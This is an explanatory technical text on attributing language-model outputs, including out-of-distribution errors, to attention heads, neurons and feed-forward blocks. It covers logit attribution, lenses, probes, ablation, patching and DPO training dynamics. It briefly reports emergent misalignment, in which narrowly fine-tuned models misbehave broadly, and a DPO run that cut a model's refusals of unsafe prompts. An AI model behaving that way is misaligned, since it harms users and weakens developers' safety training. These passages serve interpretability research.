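# Attributing out-of-distribution behaviour in language models to internal components

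## What a component is, what counts as out of distribution, and what DPO trains

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or other piece of text), given the text so far. Nearly all current models are transformers, which build each prediction by adding up the outputs of many smaller parts. Component attribution means estimating how much each part contributed to a particular output. Researchers use it to explain errors, to judge whether the way a model reached a correct answer will also work on other inputs, and to find out what further training changed inside a model.

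Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", but completes "The Australian parliament sits in the city of" with "Sydney". The model's weights are the same in both runs. An attribution study tries to find out which parts of the network caused the wrong answer, either by responding differently to the second prompt or by failing to do so when they should have. Failures of this kind are easy to provoke. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put single-character typos into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in only 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 66.7% to 51.01%. OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, even though most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo. Typos are a cruder change than rewording,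 but in both cases the model's answer changes even though the meaning of the question barely does.

### Heads, feed-forward blocks and value vectors

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers), called the residual stream, at every token position. The vector starts as an encoding of the token and passes through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads and one feed-forward block. Each of these components reads the stream and adds its output back in. The final vector is therefore the starting encoding plus the outputs of all the components. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives this decomposition in full.

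Attention heads carry information from one position to another. At position $i$, a head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, multiplies the stream at each of those positions by a learned matrix $W_{OV}$, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

The weights sum to one and depend on how well a "query" computed at position $i$ matches the "keys" computed at the other positions. In the Australian example, a head at the last token might put most of its weight on the word "Australian" and copy information about the country to the last position.

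A feed-forward block, often abbreviated MLP, works on one position at a time. It contains many neurons, and each neuron $u$ has a key vector $k_u$, which acts as a pattern detector, and a value vector $v_u$, which is the direction the neuron writes into the stream. The block's output is

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u m_u v_u, \qquad m_u = g(k_u \cdot x)$$

where $g$ is a non-linear function and $m_u$ is the neuron's activation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, likewise define a neuron as a pair of key and value weights. Recent models such as Llama, Gemma and Mistral compute the activation with an extra gating step. Their blocks still output a weighted sum of value vectors, as Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, point out before using the formula to study how fine-tuning makes a model less toxic. From here on, "component" means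 an attention head, a feed-forward block, or a single neuron in such a block.

The formula splits each neuron's output into a value vector and an activation $m_u$ that scales it. A new prompt changes the activations but not the value vectors, which are weights, whereas fine-tuning can change both.

To make a prediction, the model multiplies the final residual vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces scores called logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers usually track a logit difference instead, which is one candidate token's logit minus another's, here "Canberra" minus "Sydney". Because the final vector is a sum over components, the logit difference is too. However, models rescale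 the vector just before the unembedding, so the sum is exact only if the analyst treats the scaling factor as a constant.

For example, suppose one neuron's value vector adds 0.8 to the Canberra–Sydney difference per unit of activation, and another's subtracts 1.5. On the familiar prompt, their activations are 2.0 and 0.4, so together they contribute 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 in favour of Canberra. On the reworded prompt, their activations are 0.5 and 1.2, so they contribute 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4. Their contribution has shifted by 2.4 towards Sydney, and each neuron accounts for half of the shift. This counts only what the two neurons write directly to the output, not any effect they have through later layers.

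### Three uses of "out of distribution"

Data are out of distribution (OOD) when they do not come from the same distribution as a reference set. Researchers apply the term to prompts, responses, and behaviour after fine-tuning, and the reference set is different for each.

OOD most often describes prompts. A prompt is OOD if it is unlike the model's training text or, in attribution work, unlike the discovery set, the prompts on which researchers first located a component. A prompt can be OOD by one of these standards but not the other. For example, if a discovery set consists of one sentence template filled in with different names, an ordinary rewording of the template falls outside the discovery set but well within the training data.

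Behaviour learned in fine-tuning can also spread to inputs unlike the fine-tuning examples. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model fine-tuned on narrow examples of bad conduct then misbehaves on unrelated questions. These questions may be typical of the very large body of text used in pretraining, the model's initial training, and OOD only relative to the small fine-tuning set.

Finally, a response can be OOD even when the prompt is not. A preference dataset lists, for each prompt, one response that annotators preferred and one that they rejected. Any other response the model might give is OOD in this sense. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term this way, as does *Rethinking DPO* (2025), which takes the summed probability of the two listed responses as the in-distribution total.

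A claim about OOD behaviour is hard to check unless the study names its reference distribution, which is often impossible to do precisely for pretraining data. *LUNA* (2023) describes the training data of large models as often inaccessible or too large to explore, and *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the scarcity of OOD-detection research on such models mainly to this problem. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) adds that a pretrained model may already have seen part of the test data. A drop in its score then reflects the test's distance from everything the model has read, rather than from the fine-tuning set alone. The typo experiment has this weakness because web text is full of misspellings. A misspelled exam question is unusual compared with the clean exam, but probably not compared with Llama's pretraining data.

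There are a few ways around the problem, each with a cost:

- **Train a model from scratch.** Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 650 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple stories generated by GPT-4 in which they expected no typos. They used single characters as tokens, so that a typo could not also change how the model splits up a word. For this model a typo really is new. When every word contained one, the residual stream at layer 6 activated nearly 30% more features, as counted by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses each vector as a combination of a few learned directions). The cost is that the model is tiny.
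- **Use a model whose corpus is public.** *LMD3* (2024) counts any text taken directly from the deduplicated Pile, an open training corpus, as in-distribution and everything else as OOD, including all 14,042 MMLU test questions. The rule is explicit but blunt, since a light paraphrase of a sentence in the Pile ends up in the same class as text in an invented language.
- **Collect text published after the training cutoff.** *LUNA* describes this practice and notes that such benchmarks soon go out of date as models continue to develop. A recent date also does not guarantee unfamiliar content.

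### The DPO loss

After pretraining, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to raise the probability of each token in example responses. Many then train on preferences. The older method fits a separate reward model to the preference data and optimises the language model against it with reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and Nemotron 3 among recent models that used DPO or a mixture containing it. He thinks, though, that most laboratories now have the resources for methods that could achieve better results.

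For one pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model from which training starts. Each fraction divides a response's probability under $\pi_\theta$ by its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The natural logarithm of this fraction is the log-ratio, which is zero if the probability hasn't changed and negative if the response has become less likely. The sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Larger values of the constant $\beta$ keep the model closer to the reference.

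At the start the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) ≈ 0.693. Suppose β = 0.1 and, after some training, the preferred response has a log-ratio of −1 and the rejected one −11. The gap is 10, multiplying by β gives 1, and the loss is −log σ(1) ≈ 0.313. The loss that DPO minimises has more than halved, even though both responses have become less likely. If their probabilities under the reference model were 0.20 and 0.10, they are now about 0.074 and less than 0.000002. The combined probability of all other responses, none of which were in the data, has risen from 0.70 to about 0.93.

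The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios, so log-ratios of +1 and −9 would have produced the same loss, with the probability of the preferred response rising from 0.20 to 0.54. The loss stays above zero at any finite gap, so the pair keeps affecting training. The factor that scales its gradient is σ(0) = 0.5 at the start and still σ(−1) ≈ 0.27 in the worked example.

Many fine-tuning runs, with DPO or otherwise, use a LoRA adapter to save memory. The original weight matrix stays frozen, and training adjusts only two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 8, training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The adapter also helps attribution, because the added matrices contain the whole difference between the model before and after fine-tuning.

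### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call it likelihood displacement when the loss falls while preferred responses become less likely on average. The displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To show that this can happen in a very simple setting, they trained three small and mid-sized models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs at the point of largest decrease, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

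The logit difference helps explain this odd result. With one-token answers, DPO widens the logit difference between the two tokens (less its value under the reference model), and the most direct way to do this is to push the final residual vector along the unembedding vector of "No" minus that of "Never". The two words have similar meanings, so the subtraction can cancel much of what their vectors share. The logit of any third token whose vector aligns with the remainder also rises. An analyst who tracks only the difference between the chosen and rejected tokens after DPO would record a success and miss the token the model now prefers. This effect also matters for safety training. When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on a standard test dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs whose two responses had the most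 similar internal representations prevented the drop.

Researchers disagree about how far the DPO loss itself is to blame when probability shifts to responses outside the preference data. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses, a reference model that never produces the third, and one pair preferring the first to the second. The loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, so a model that gives 0.1 to the first and 0.9 to the third minimises it. *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that training could never produce this model, because a response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. The paper suggests that the problem may be due less to the loss than to the lack of the regularisation used by PPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples the model's own responses and penalises drift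 from the reference on them. The objection seems right about the three-response case, but it has limited reach because a softmax over finite logits never gives any response a probability of exactly zero. When Xu and colleagues trained a model on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response not covered by the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23.

There are also reasons to think the loss is at least partly responsible. *Rethinking DPO* tracked the summed probability of chosen and rejected responses and found that it declined steadily under DPO but stayed high under a modified loss called BDPO. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from a second optimisation problem, which penalises drift from the reference only on responses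 in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset would earn at least as high a reward, every optimum of that second problem reduces the responses in the dataset to at most 1/e (about 37%) of their reference probability. The log-ratio of −1 in the worked example is exactly this bound. The theorem describes solutions that the loss permits, but does not show that training finds them.

When DPO lowers the probability of the responses in its training pairs, the lost probability is spread unevenly over the responses outside them. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained the small model Pythia-410M on a dataset of human preferences about assistant replies. The log-probability of chosen responses fell by 11.90, that of rejected responses by 26.35, and that of unrelated responses by 27.55, while that of the model's single most likely output rose by 5.85. *Learning Dynamics of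 Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect, in which pushing down an already improbable response concentrates probability on whichever output was already most likely. The effect grows stronger late in training, as rejected responses become less likely. Responses outside the pairs can therefore gain probability as a group even while most of them lose it individually. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) notes that the loss contains no explicit signal to raise a high-quality response that is missing from the pairs, so any rise in its probability is a side effect. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both chosen and rejected responses also fell on a held-out test set, so the decline is not confined to the training pairs.

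## Reading each component's contribution from a forward pass

Direct logit attribution is the way to attribute an output that takes the least computation. It involves running the model once, recording the vector each component writes at the last token position, and measuring how far each vector pushes the prediction towards one answer or another. It doesn't require changing the model, but it leaves out some of what components do.

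### Splitting a logit difference

Write $e$ for the starting encoding of the last token and $o_c$ for the output of component $c$, which together add up to the final residual vector. Just before the unembedding, Llama and similar models divide this vector by its root-mean-square size $\rho$ and multiply each entry by a learned constant. (GPT-2 also subtracts the mean, which does not affect the argument.) Let $\gamma$ be the vector of learned constants and $U$ a token's unembedding vector, and combine them into one direction:

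$$w = \gamma \odot (U_{\text{Canberra}} - U_{\text{Sydney}})$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The logit difference is then

$$\text{logit}(\text{Canberra}) - \text{logit}(\text{Sydney}) = \frac{w \cdot e}{\rho} + \sum_c \frac{w \cdot o_c}{\rho}$$

and each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution.

The split requires the analyst to hold $\rho$ fixed at the value it took in that run. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) points out that this makes the normalisation linear without changing the computed result.

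The contributions must add up to the model's logit difference, so the analyst can check the arithmetic. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) reports an average discrepancy of 0.045 in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B, both open models. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) reports a sum 0.04 above a logit difference of 4.31. A good match shows that the analyst has left nothing out, but the resulting explanation may still be wrong.

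Ferrando and colleagues show that the same dot product can break these contributions down further. A neuron with activation $m_u$ and value vector $v_u$ contributes $m_u (w \cdot v_u)/\rho$. An analyst can also split an attention head's contribution by the positions it read from, to see how much came from the word "Australian".

### An invented example

Suppose an analyst splits the Canberra–Sydney difference into head A, feed-forward block B and everything else, first on the familiar prompt and then on the reworded one. These numbers are invented:

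| | Familiar prompt | Shifted prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3.0 | +0.5 | −2.5 |
| Block B | +1.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| Everything else | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Total | +3.5 | −1.5 | −5.0 |

A and B each account for half of the 5-point fall. A's contribution still favours Canberra, but much less than before, while B's switches to favouring Sydney. An analyst who looked only at the shifted prompt would blame B and count A as helpful, missing A's half of the fall.

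The finer split narrows down the cause. A may be attending to a different word, or copying something different from the same word. B's value vectors are the same in both runs, so its contribution must have fallen because its neurons' activations changed, $\rho$ changed, or both.

Real decompositions are rarely this concentrated. When Gao and Gao compared matched prompts that differed in one sentence, the logit difference in Qwen3-4B changed by 1.33. It took 14 heads to account for half of the direct change and 46 to account for 80%.

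### Effects that pass through later components

The table counts only direct effects, but a component's total effect also includes its influence on later components. If B supports Canberra only when A has written information about Australia into the stream, then A's failure caused B's, and repairing A would recover all 5 points. The table would look the same if A and B had failed independently.

Gao and Gao found a chain of this kind in Qwen3-4B. Their prompts listed example sentences, each followed by an arbitrary label such as "foo" or "bar" that depended on its class, and ended with a new sentence for the model to label. With twelve examples, the right label led by 0.68 on average. Heads in the last six layers contributed +0.66 directly, while heads in layers 21–29 contributed only +0.14, even though they are the ones that look up the label in the prompt. In a separate test on six-example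 prompts, they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class but kept its label, which reduced the right answer's lead. They then copied the outputs of twenty heads in layers 21–29 from the altered run into the original one, a technique called activation patching. This reproduced about 60% of the difference between the two runs. Only about a third of that effect went straight to the logits, and the rest passed through the last six layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, blocking the route through the late layers did not reduce the effect, so the amount that direct attribution misses varies between models.

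Later components can also erase what an earlier one wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a four-layer model in which six of the eight third-layer heads together remove about 90% of one first-layer head's output. Direct logit attribution still gives the first-layer head a large score on some prompts. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", for example, the head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". It still appeared to favour "bottom" when Janiak and colleagues fed it 300 unrelated texts instead, so it could not have been using the prompt to choose. This constant score cancels when analysts subtract one prompt's contributions from another's, as in the A and B table, but it misleads them if they rank components on a single prompt.

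A head's output may also point towards the answer only after a later feed-forward block transforms it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that no linear reading of the residual stream can detect this, because the feed-forward step is non-linear.

These problems extend beyond special cases. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts, both by direct contribution and by ablation (replacing the layer's output). The two measures correlated poorly except in the late layers.

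### Normalisation that changes with the input

Treating $\rho$ as a constant makes the contributions add up, but removing a component would change $\rho$ and so rescale the other contributions. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). They subtracted each head's output from the final residual vector, recomputed the normalisation, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct logit attribution. On average, the two differed by 49% of the true effect's size. The error was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to work without this normalisation.

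The 49% figure may overstate the problem for logit differences. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, which include a part that all tokens share. Rescaling changes that part too, but it cancels in a difference. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared corrected and uncorrected results on a number-comparison task and found that they differed only in magnitude.

Some neurons, though, act mainly through $\rho$. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Medium. These neurons have large weights and affect all logits almost equally, so their effects nearly cancel in any logit difference, and direct attribution scores them near zero. But fixing any one of them at its average activation made the model's predictions worse, while doing the same in the version without normalisation had no effect.

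For out-of-distribution work, the main concern is that $\rho$ differs between the two prompts. If it rose from 2 to 3 while head A wrote the same vector, A's contribution would fall from 3.0 to 2.0. The ranking of components within one run would be unaffected, but part of the change between runs would come from $\rho$ rather than from A's output. Reporting $\rho$ for both runs lets readers see this effect.

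### Reading vectors as words

Direct logit attribution requires the analyst to choose the candidate tokens in advance. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does not. It takes the residual vector $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$, applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix $W_U$, and lists the tokens with the highest scores:

$$\hat{y}_\ell = \text{Norm}_{\text{final}}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

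The result is the prediction the model would make if it skipped all its remaining layers. For a fixed pair of tokens, this prediction is a running total of the direct contributions so far, apart from differences in scale. If A comes before B in the invented example, their contributions on the shifted prompt bring the total to +0.5 after A and −1.0 after B. The lens would show the switch to Sydney at B, even if A's failure caused it.

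Lens readings from early layers are the least reliable. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that these layers often produce apparently unrelated continuations, and that information the model uses later may not appear among the top tokens. Zhang and colleagues suggest a possible reason: the lens assumes that intermediate vectors use the same directions for the same words as the final layer does. They also describe work on multilingual models whose middle layers represent concepts in a largely English-centred way before the last layers return to the target language. Such a model could have computed much of a correct French answer before any French word ranked highly.

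A common remedy is the "tuned lens", which learns a separate correction for each layer before applying the unembedding. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) describes it as a fix for intermediate vectors that sit in a rotated coordinate system. However, a flexible correction may learn to predict the answer itself instead of translating the information already in the vector. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) therefore restricts the correction to rescaling and shifting individual entries. The paper studies function vectors, which carry a compact description of a task, and argues that they can steer a model even though the logit lens cannot decode them. A component that wrote such a vector could have a large effect on the model's behaviour even if the logit lens showed only a meaningless list of words.

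Analysts can read single components in the same way. Projecting a neuron's value vector through $W_U$ gives the tokens that the neuron promotes when its activation is positive, and this list is the same for every prompt. Studies of how DPO reduces toxicity use such projections to find neurons that promote toxic words. But Zhang and colleagues caution that the assumption of shared directions may hold less well for the outputs of individual components than for the whole residual stream.

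Vocabulary readings are perhaps most useful for suggesting what to test. In *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, Sakarvadia (2024) compared readings from GPT-2's attention heads on questions that named an entity with readings on equivalent questions that only described it. The model answered the second kind less reliably. She then added relevant words, such as "The Great Barrier Reef", to the model's activations at chosen layers. This often made the right answer more likely, by up to 424%. That increase is relative, so the right answer may still be improbable.

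### Projecting onto a probe direction

Some properties, such as whether a sentence is hostile, do not correspond to any single token. To study one, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. A linear probe learns a direction $p$, and the projection of the residual stream onto it splits up just as a logit difference does:

$$p \cdot h_\ell = p \cdot e + \sum_{c\ \text{up to layer}\ \ell} p \cdot o_c$$

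Each term shows how much one component moves the stream towards or away from "hostile". If the probe reads the stream before normalisation, there is no $\rho$ to hold fixed.

This method's weak point is the choice of direction. A logit difference takes its direction from the model's own output weights, but a researcher has to train a probe, which may pick up a property that the model never uses. Ferrando and colleagues stress that an accurate probe shows only a correlation between activations and labels.

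### The bracket-sequence study

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested this gap between decoding and use in models with two layers and one attention head per layer. They trained the models on nested brackets of 20 types, up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unclosed bracket. The models were right 98.2% to 100% of the time when that bracket was at least ten positions back.

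Probes on the stream after the last layer predicted two other properties of the sequence, with correlations of 0.67 for depth (the number of open brackets) and 0.35 for the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. On sequences at least twice as long as any in the probes' training set, both correlations fell to 0.18, while the model's accuracy stayed above 99%. These sequences were out of distribution only for the probes, since the model's training data included sequences of up to 512 tokens. So a probe's failure on new inputs is weak evidence that the model has changed what it does.

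Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions that the distance probe had found and, separately, stopped the second-layer head from attending to the matching opening bracket. As controls, they removed random directions and blocked random attention links.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove 2 distance directions | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | −0.015 | −0.485 |
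| Remove 16 distance directions | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | −0.967 | −0.014 |

The attention figures come from harder versions of the task, in which removing the depth direction also had no effect.

To find where the lookup happens, they changed an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing one, then copied activations at the closing position from the original run. Copying the stream from just before the second layer's attention recovered essentially none of the correct predictions, while copying it from just after gave a recovery rate of 1.000. They acknowledge that the architecture guarantees the second result, because the rest of the computation can then only reproduce the original output. The near-zero result is more informative because it shows that the bracket's identity had not reached the closing position before that attention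 step.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model encodes depth and distance but relies on the attention link. But in an experiment in their appendix, removing probe-aligned directions from the head's queries and keys cut its attention to the matching bracket by 0.78 to 0.89, from a normal level of about 0.98 or more. The decoded information does seem to help the head find the right bracket. The probes read the stream after the last layer, when only the unembedding is left to apply. If they also removed the directions there, as their description suggests, the null result rules out only a direct effect on the output.

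The component that performed the lookup also varied between training runs. In one additional run, the first layer's head performed it instead, and the model reached comparable accuracy.

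## Removing or replacing a component to test its effect

In the invented example, direct attribution could not show whether head A's failure on the reworded prompt caused feed-forward block B's failure, but an intervention can. The analyst runs the model again on the same prompt, overwrites one component's output, and lets every later component recompute from the altered residual stream. The resulting change in the logit difference is the component's total effect.

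Write $o$ for the component's own output on the prompt, $v$ for the value that replaces it, and $f(v)$ for the Canberra–Sydney logit difference after the replacement. The measured effect is

$$f(v) - f(o)$$

The analyst has to choose $v$, and different choices test different things.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets $v = 0$, which shows how the rest of the model behaves when the component writes nothing. However, part of what a component writes may be the same on every prompt, and the later layers were trained with that constant part present. Zero ablation removes the constant along with everything specific to the prompt, so a large effect may mean only that the model depends on the constant.

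Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set. This keeps the part of the output that is constant across inputs, so it tests whether the prediction depends on how this output differs from a typical one. Averaging over familiar prompts tests whether B's departure from its usual behaviour caused the OOD error. Averaging over the reworded prompts may hide the cause, because if B fails in the same way on all of them, the average contains the failure.

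Replacing a component's output with its average over many prompts may insert a vector that the component never produces. Resample ablation avoids this by inserting the component's output on another prompt, drawn at random. Repeating the test over many draws shows how much the prediction depends on the component having processed the original prompt rather than another. Because later components are non-linear, the average result over these draws can differ from the result of inserting the average output.

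The table shows these choices applied to B on the shifted prompt, where A and everything else happen to cancel. We assume for now that no later component changes its output. The mean and the resampled values are invented.

| Replacement for B's output | B's contribution | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over familiar prompts | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Output on three random familiar prompts | −0.4, +0.9, +1.3 | −0.4, +0.9, +1.3 |
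| Output on the matched familiar prompt | +1.0 | +1.0 |

B's effect is 1.5 under zero ablation, 2.1 under mean ablation and 2.5 in the last row, so a study that reports an effect without saying what replaced the component leaves out part of the result.

### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching, the last row of the table, copies a component's activation from one run into another. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) calls it an interchange intervention. It compares two particular prompts, so it suits the question of why a model answers one correctly and the other wrongly.

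Copying a component's output from the familiar run into the shifted one tests whether repairing that component alone is enough to restore the right answer. Copying in the other direction tests whether damaging it alone is enough to make the model lose the right answer.

The two tests can give different results. Repairing either A or B in the shifted run raises the logit difference from −1.5 to +1.0, which restores the answer "Canberra". Damaging either one in the familiar run lowers the difference from +3.5 to +1.0, but the model still answers "Canberra". An analyst who ran only the second test and recorded only the answers would conclude that neither component mattered. Together, the tests show that the error occurs only when both components fail.

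These numbers apply when A and B fail independently. If A's failure caused B's, repairing A would bring the total back to +3.5, while repairing B would still give only +1.0, so we can distinguish the two cases by patching.

Rewording a prompt complicates activation patching because it usually changes the number of tokens, so activations from the middle of one prompt have no obvious counterpart in the other. The analyst then has to patch only at positions that correspond, such as the last token, or choose a rewording of the same length.

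### Self-repair

Suppose now that a later head reads the stream after the analyst has set B to its familiar value, and that the head's contribution falls by 0.8 as a result. The logit difference on the shifted prompt becomes

$$-1.5 + 2.5 - 0.8 = +0.2$$

rather than +1.0. B's direct effect is 2.5, but its total effect is 1.7. To measure both, the analyst can run the patch twice, once holding all later components at their original outputs and once letting them recompute.

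Researchers call this kind of offset self-repair. The name comes from experiments in which later components partly compensate for the removal of a helpful one. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. In the invented case, the offset favours the wrong answer. If the offset had been 1.2 instead of 0.8, the patched model would still have answered "Sydney", with a logit difference of −0.2, and a test that counted only changed answers would have missed B's effect.

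A change in the normalisation factor $\rho$ can also offset part of an effect. A small effect from ablating one component is therefore weak evidence that the component does little. Ablating several together can reveal components that compensate for one another, but Arora and colleagues note that a complete causal account of $n$ components would need $2^n$ runs.

### Attribution patching and integrated gradients

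Even testing components one at a time is expensive when there are thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If $o$ is a component's output on the shifted prompt and $o'$ its output on the familiar one, a first-order Taylor approximation gives

$$f(o') \approx f(o) + (o' - o) \cdot \nabla f(o)$$

Subtracting $f(o)$ from both sides leaves an estimate of the patching effect:

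$$f(o') - f(o) \approx (o' - o) \cdot \nabla f(o)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(o)$ measures how fast the logit difference changes as the component's output moves away from $o$. However many components there are, the analyst needs only two forward passes to record their outputs and one backward pass, the same procedure that computes gradients in training, to get all their gradients. Arora and colleagues point out that the method is the same as "input times gradient", from earlier work on explaining neural networks.

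The approximation assumes that the slope is constant from $o$ to $o'$. Let $t$ track B's output as it moves from its shifted value ($t = 0$) to its familiar value ($t = 1$). B's direct contribution rises with a constant slope of 2.5. Suppose the later head does nothing until $t = 0.6$ and then lowers the logit difference by 0.8 over the rest of the path, a slope of −2. The total slope at the start is 2.5, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 2.5 and misses the self-repair. A gradient taken at the other end would give 0.5. The true total effect is 2.5 − 0.8 = 1.7.

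Integrated gradients average the slope along the path. In this example, the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps are 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and their average is 1.7. In language models the usual version moves the whole input gradually from a source prompt $s$ to a base prompt $b$, and scores a component with output $h$ as

$$(h(b) - h(s)) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_h \ell\left(x^{(i)}\right), \qquad x^{(i)} = \frac{i}{m}\,b + \left(1 - \frac{i}{m}\right)s$$

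where $\ell$ is the logit difference and $m$ the number of steps. The prompts here are embeddings (vectors that represent the tokens), since words themselves have no midpoint. Each step needs its own backward pass. Arora and colleagues note that this formula is not strictly correct for components inside the network, because $h$ may not change evenly along the path. The exact version, called conductance, seemed to agree with it closely in their tests.

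A single gradient can be misleading, for example in attention. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one word, a small change in the input barely alters the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. But a larger change might redirect the head completely.

### Learned masks

A third approach is to learn which components the model needs. Each component gets a mask weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and its output becomes a mixture of what it computes in the current run and what it output on a source prompt:

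$$\alpha\, h_{\text{current}} + (1 - \alpha)\, h_{\text{source}}$$

Training adjusts the masks, and leaves the model's weights alone, so as to keep the right answer while replacing as many components as possible. Earlier methods add a penalty for keeping components, which researchers have to tune, and they need a new training run for each circuit size. (A circuit is a subset of components that supposedly carries out a behaviour.)

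Matryoshka Attribution learns one ranking for all sizes. At every training step it draws a random budget $k$, the number of components to keep, and computes the masks from the components' scores $s_c$:

$$\alpha_c = \sigma(s_c + c_k)$$

with the shift $c_k$ chosen so that the masks add up to $k$. For four components with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 and a budget of two, the shift is zero and the masks are about 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. A larger budget raises all four masks but keeps their order, so the small circuits sit inside the larger ones like nested dolls. Arora and colleagues also prove a link to the gradient methods. After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are approximately a reweighted form of integrated gradients, measured relative to the average component. Further training can then correct errors in that first estimate.

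They tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has 12 combinations of task and model, with models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark keeps the top $k$ components, gives all others their outputs from a source prompt, and measures the logit difference $L(k)$. With $N$ components in total, faithfulness is

$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{L(k) - L(0)}{L(N) - L(0)}$$

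A circuit's performance is scaled to be 0 when the analyst replaces every component and 1 when the model is intact. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of this scaled performance as the circuit grows from 0.1% to 100% of the components. A random ranking of components gets about 0.25. Arora and colleagues added a score called compactness, which counts how often the circuit still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

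The table gives averages on the validation set for rankings of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The CPR figures for activation patching are means of the twelve reported scores.

| Method | Model passes per task | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, repairing one component | 63,000–144,000 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Activation patching, damaging one component | 63,000–144,000 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
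| Attribution patching | 100–1,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 500–5,000 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1,000–10,000 | 1.30 | 0.47 |
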